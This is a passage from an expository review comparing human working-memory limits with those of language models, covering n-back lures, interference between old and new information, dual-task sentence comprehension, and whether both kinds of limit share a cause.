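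### The human signs, one by one

| Sign of limited working memory in people | Do language models show it? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls as the number of items grows | Often, for example on n-back and value-updating tasks, but models can repeat 50 digits almost perfectly |
| Errors cluster on lures | Yes, on n-back tasks |
| Recent items intrude or have an advantage | Yes on n-back tasks, but the reverse in one large updating study |
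| Capacity goes with general ability | Yes, across models |
| A second task lowers performance | Sometimes, and often for reasons other than memory |
| People group items into chunks | Only loose counterparts |
| Memories may decay over time | No direct counterpart within a forward pass |

Hu and Lewis's finding that a model may use the wrong distance also applies to the spatial n-back task. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, gave models this task with the grid shown as text or as an image. Sensitivity fell sharply as n rose. But the rule that best fitted the preferences of two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters was always a comparison with the previous grid, even when the instructions were to compare with the grid two or three back. Most of the models in Gong's letter task used the right distance, perhaps because his prompts included solved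 sequences.

Liang and colleagues' results also help explain why ChatGPT did better with larger grids in earlier work. In a small grid, the X often returns to a cell it occupied recently, which creates more lures. With nine cells, the models sometimes stopped reporting matches altogether.

Xiong and colleagues found that models with better working memory also did better on standard benchmarks, and they compare this to the link between working memory and intelligence in people. But models differ widely in size and training, and either could raise both scores. A better test, suggested by Lin, Keysar and Epley's result, is whether a model's working memory score predicts how much extra belief changes reduce its performance, after accounting for its general ability.

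Chunking in people depends on what they know. A language model's tokenizer also groups common strings of letters, but by a fixed rule applied before the network runs. In the hidden-object game, a closer counterpart to chunking would be for the model to treat "D moves the apple to the box and back" as a single event that changes nothing. A model that did this should handle the round trip more accurately than two unrelated changes of belief.

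Decay is hard to apply to a forward pass because no time passes within it between the start and end of a story. The nearest counterpart is the amount of text between an event and the question. Ackerman's extra events increased this distance but had no consistent effect on nonthinking models. Psychologists doubt that decay explains the human limit, so its absence from models is only weak evidence against the comparison.

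### Old facts and new facts

After someone changes their phone number, the old number may make the new one harder to recall. Psychologists call this proactive interference. Later, the new number may make the old one harder to recall, which is retroactive interference. When people learn pairs of words, retroactive interference is usually stronger.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, found the opposite in all 39 models they compared. Old information interfered more with the recall of new information than new information did with the recall of old. The models read a stream of updates to 46 categories, much like Wang and Sun's, and then had to give either the first value in each category or the latest. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% on both questions, but with 300 it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest.

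Chattaraj and Raj suggest that this comes from the transformer design. Every later token can attend to the early tokens, so early information may gain more influence. But the size of the gap varied greatly between models. They scored each model separately on first values and latest values, with a maximum of about 188 for each. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178.4 on first values and 170.3 on latest values, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 186.4 and 22.0. The transformer design alone does not easily explain why Claude Opus 4.5 shows almost no gap.

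The score of 22.0 could reflect a sudden collapse in accuracy. The scores measure the area under each model's accuracy curve, on a logarithmic scale. If we join the tested levels with straight lines, a model that got everything right with three values and nothing right with ten or more would score 22.0. Such a collapse would look more like a failure to do the task than like memories gradually interfering with each other. Across all the models tested, 42.5% of the errors about latest values were failures to give any value.

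The comparison with humans is also problematic because Chattaraj and Raj tested no people, and they acknowledge that the usual human pattern depends on the procedure. A lot of earlier learning can strengthen proactive interference in people too, and this test included 299 outdated values. The first values also seem to have been grouped at the start of the stream, which would make them easier to find than latest values scattered among other updates. A fair comparison would give people and models the same short stream, with the first and latest values equally easy to locate.

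Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea of a single human-like memory limit. A larger general memory should improve recall of both first and latest values, but the two scores correlated only weakly across 39 models (r = 0.21). The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 0.49, so a moderate correlation is still possible. Larger models were better at recalling first values, but size did not reliably predict recall of the latest ones.

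The direction of the errors also conflicts with the n-back results, where recent items intrude. When Chattaraj and Raj asked for the latest of three values, the wrong answers came mostly from early in the stream. So models don't seem to have one general bias that we could match to human memory. The reversal may matter little in Ackerman's game, since its stories contain few changes and the models Chattaraj and Raj tested were equally accurate in both directions when each category had only three values.

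### Solving sums while reading

A second task can also change how people reach an answer, which allows a more specific comparison with models. Under load, people rely more on plausibility and less on grammar, so they may read "The cocktail blended the bartender" to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, by Rei Emura and Saku Sugawara, tests whether models do the same.

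Emura and Sugawara mixed sums into sentences one word at a time, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". In one condition, the model solved the sums and then answered a question about the sentence. In another, it saw the same mixed text but ignored the sums, and in a third it read the plain sentence. If the load makes models rely on plausibility, solving the sums should reduce accuracy more on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, and ignoring the sums should not have the same effect.

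GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini showed this pattern in four of the six sentence types, although o3-mini and o4-mini were nearly perfect throughout, so any drops in their accuracy were small. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3 generally did no worse when they solved the sums than when they ignored them, so the broken-up text is enough to explain their drop in accuracy.

Emura and Sugawara also tested people, using easy sums. The difference in accuracy between plausible and implausible sentences was 2.5 percentage points for plain sentences, 3.5 when people ignored the sums and 6.4 when they solved them. The trend is in the same direction as in GPT-4o, but only 14 of the 33 people recruited remained after exclusions, and the researchers considered the sample too small for statistical tests.

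A shift towards plausible readings is better evidence of a human-like response to load than a general drop in accuracy. But it is weak evidence about memory within one forward pass, because the models worked out the sums before they answered the question, and the sentence stayed in their input throughout. The condition with ignored sums controls for the jumbled text, but not for the answers the model has just produced. A stricter control would have the model copy out ready-made answers to the sums before it answers the question.

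### Why such different systems might share a limit

Xiong and colleagues argue that people and models face the same problem of selecting relevant information while other information competes with it. Storing more doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. The argument doesn't require brains and transformers to be built alike. Gong found that a state-space model, whose design differs from the transformer's, also got worse at the n-back task as n rose, so attention can't be the only source of such declines.

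Sathe, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*, propose that part of the limit on working memory comes from learning. A system may have room for more items but fail to learn how to manage them. They trained a transformer on a task in which it had to maintain several symbols at once. The model always had access to everything it had seen. They varied only the number of symbols, controlling for how complicated the input looked, and found that the model was harder to train when it had more symbols to manage. They suggest that learning may limit human working memory in a similar way, in addition to any limits set by anatomy.

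This explanation is promising for models because small transformers trained specifically on working memory tasks can solve them perfectly, while much larger models trained on ordinary text can't. Tracking a belief through five changes may seldom help a model predict ordinary text. But Sathe and colleagues' result concerns slow learning, not a limit that remains after learning. If their account applies to Ackerman's game, training on stories with many belief changes should reduce the load effect, and the improvement should carry over to new stories with different objects and events. If the limit came from a fixed store, the effect would remain however much the model was trained.

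The resemblance might also arise without a shared cause, since small risks of error add up in a person or in almost any machine. A shared cause is more plausible when two systems make the same unusual mistakes, such as accepting a letter from the wrong position in the n-back task.

### Behaviour, function and mechanism

The weakest version of the analogy is that models behave like people under load, and the evidence supports this for some tasks. Wang and Sun make the stronger claim that models' resistance to interference "closely parallels" human working memory. The log-linear decline they found is real, but anyone claiming a parallel with people in general also has to explain why some models can repeat 50 digits and why the pattern of interference is reversed. Ackerman's result fits the behavioural analogy only loosely, because his human players never saw the load stories.

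A stronger version of the comparison is that something in the model does the same job as working memory. A forward pass keeps intermediate results available for later steps, and some studies have shown that changing these results changes the answer. In this broad sense, the residual stream and the stored results at earlier positions function as a working memory. But psychologists usually use the term for a limited system that different kinds of thought share. The best evidence for such a shared system in humans is that unrelated tasks impair each other, as in Qureshi and Monk's experiment. Tests of models have found a few cases of such interference, but none that clearly arise within one forward pass. Ackerman's experiment could not have revealed any because it used only one task.

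The strongest form of the comparison is that human and model limits have the same mechanism. Gong's experiments come closest to showing this, because removing the content of competing letters improved the models' decisions. Gong, like Xiong and colleagues, sees a resemblance to theories in which human memories interfere with one another. Critics can reply that this compares models with a theory about people rather than with people themselves, and that psychologists still dispute the theory. Both studies also used working memory tasks that didn't involve beliefs, so they don't establish the mechanism behind Ackerman's result.

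Interference may also occur at a different stage in humans than in language models. In Oberauer and colleagues' model of human memory, interference blurs the link between an item and its place in the list. In Gong's language models, the information about place was nearly intact but had little effect on their answers. As Gong points out, behaviour alone cannot show whether a person who gives a wrong answer retrieved the wrong item or misused the right one.
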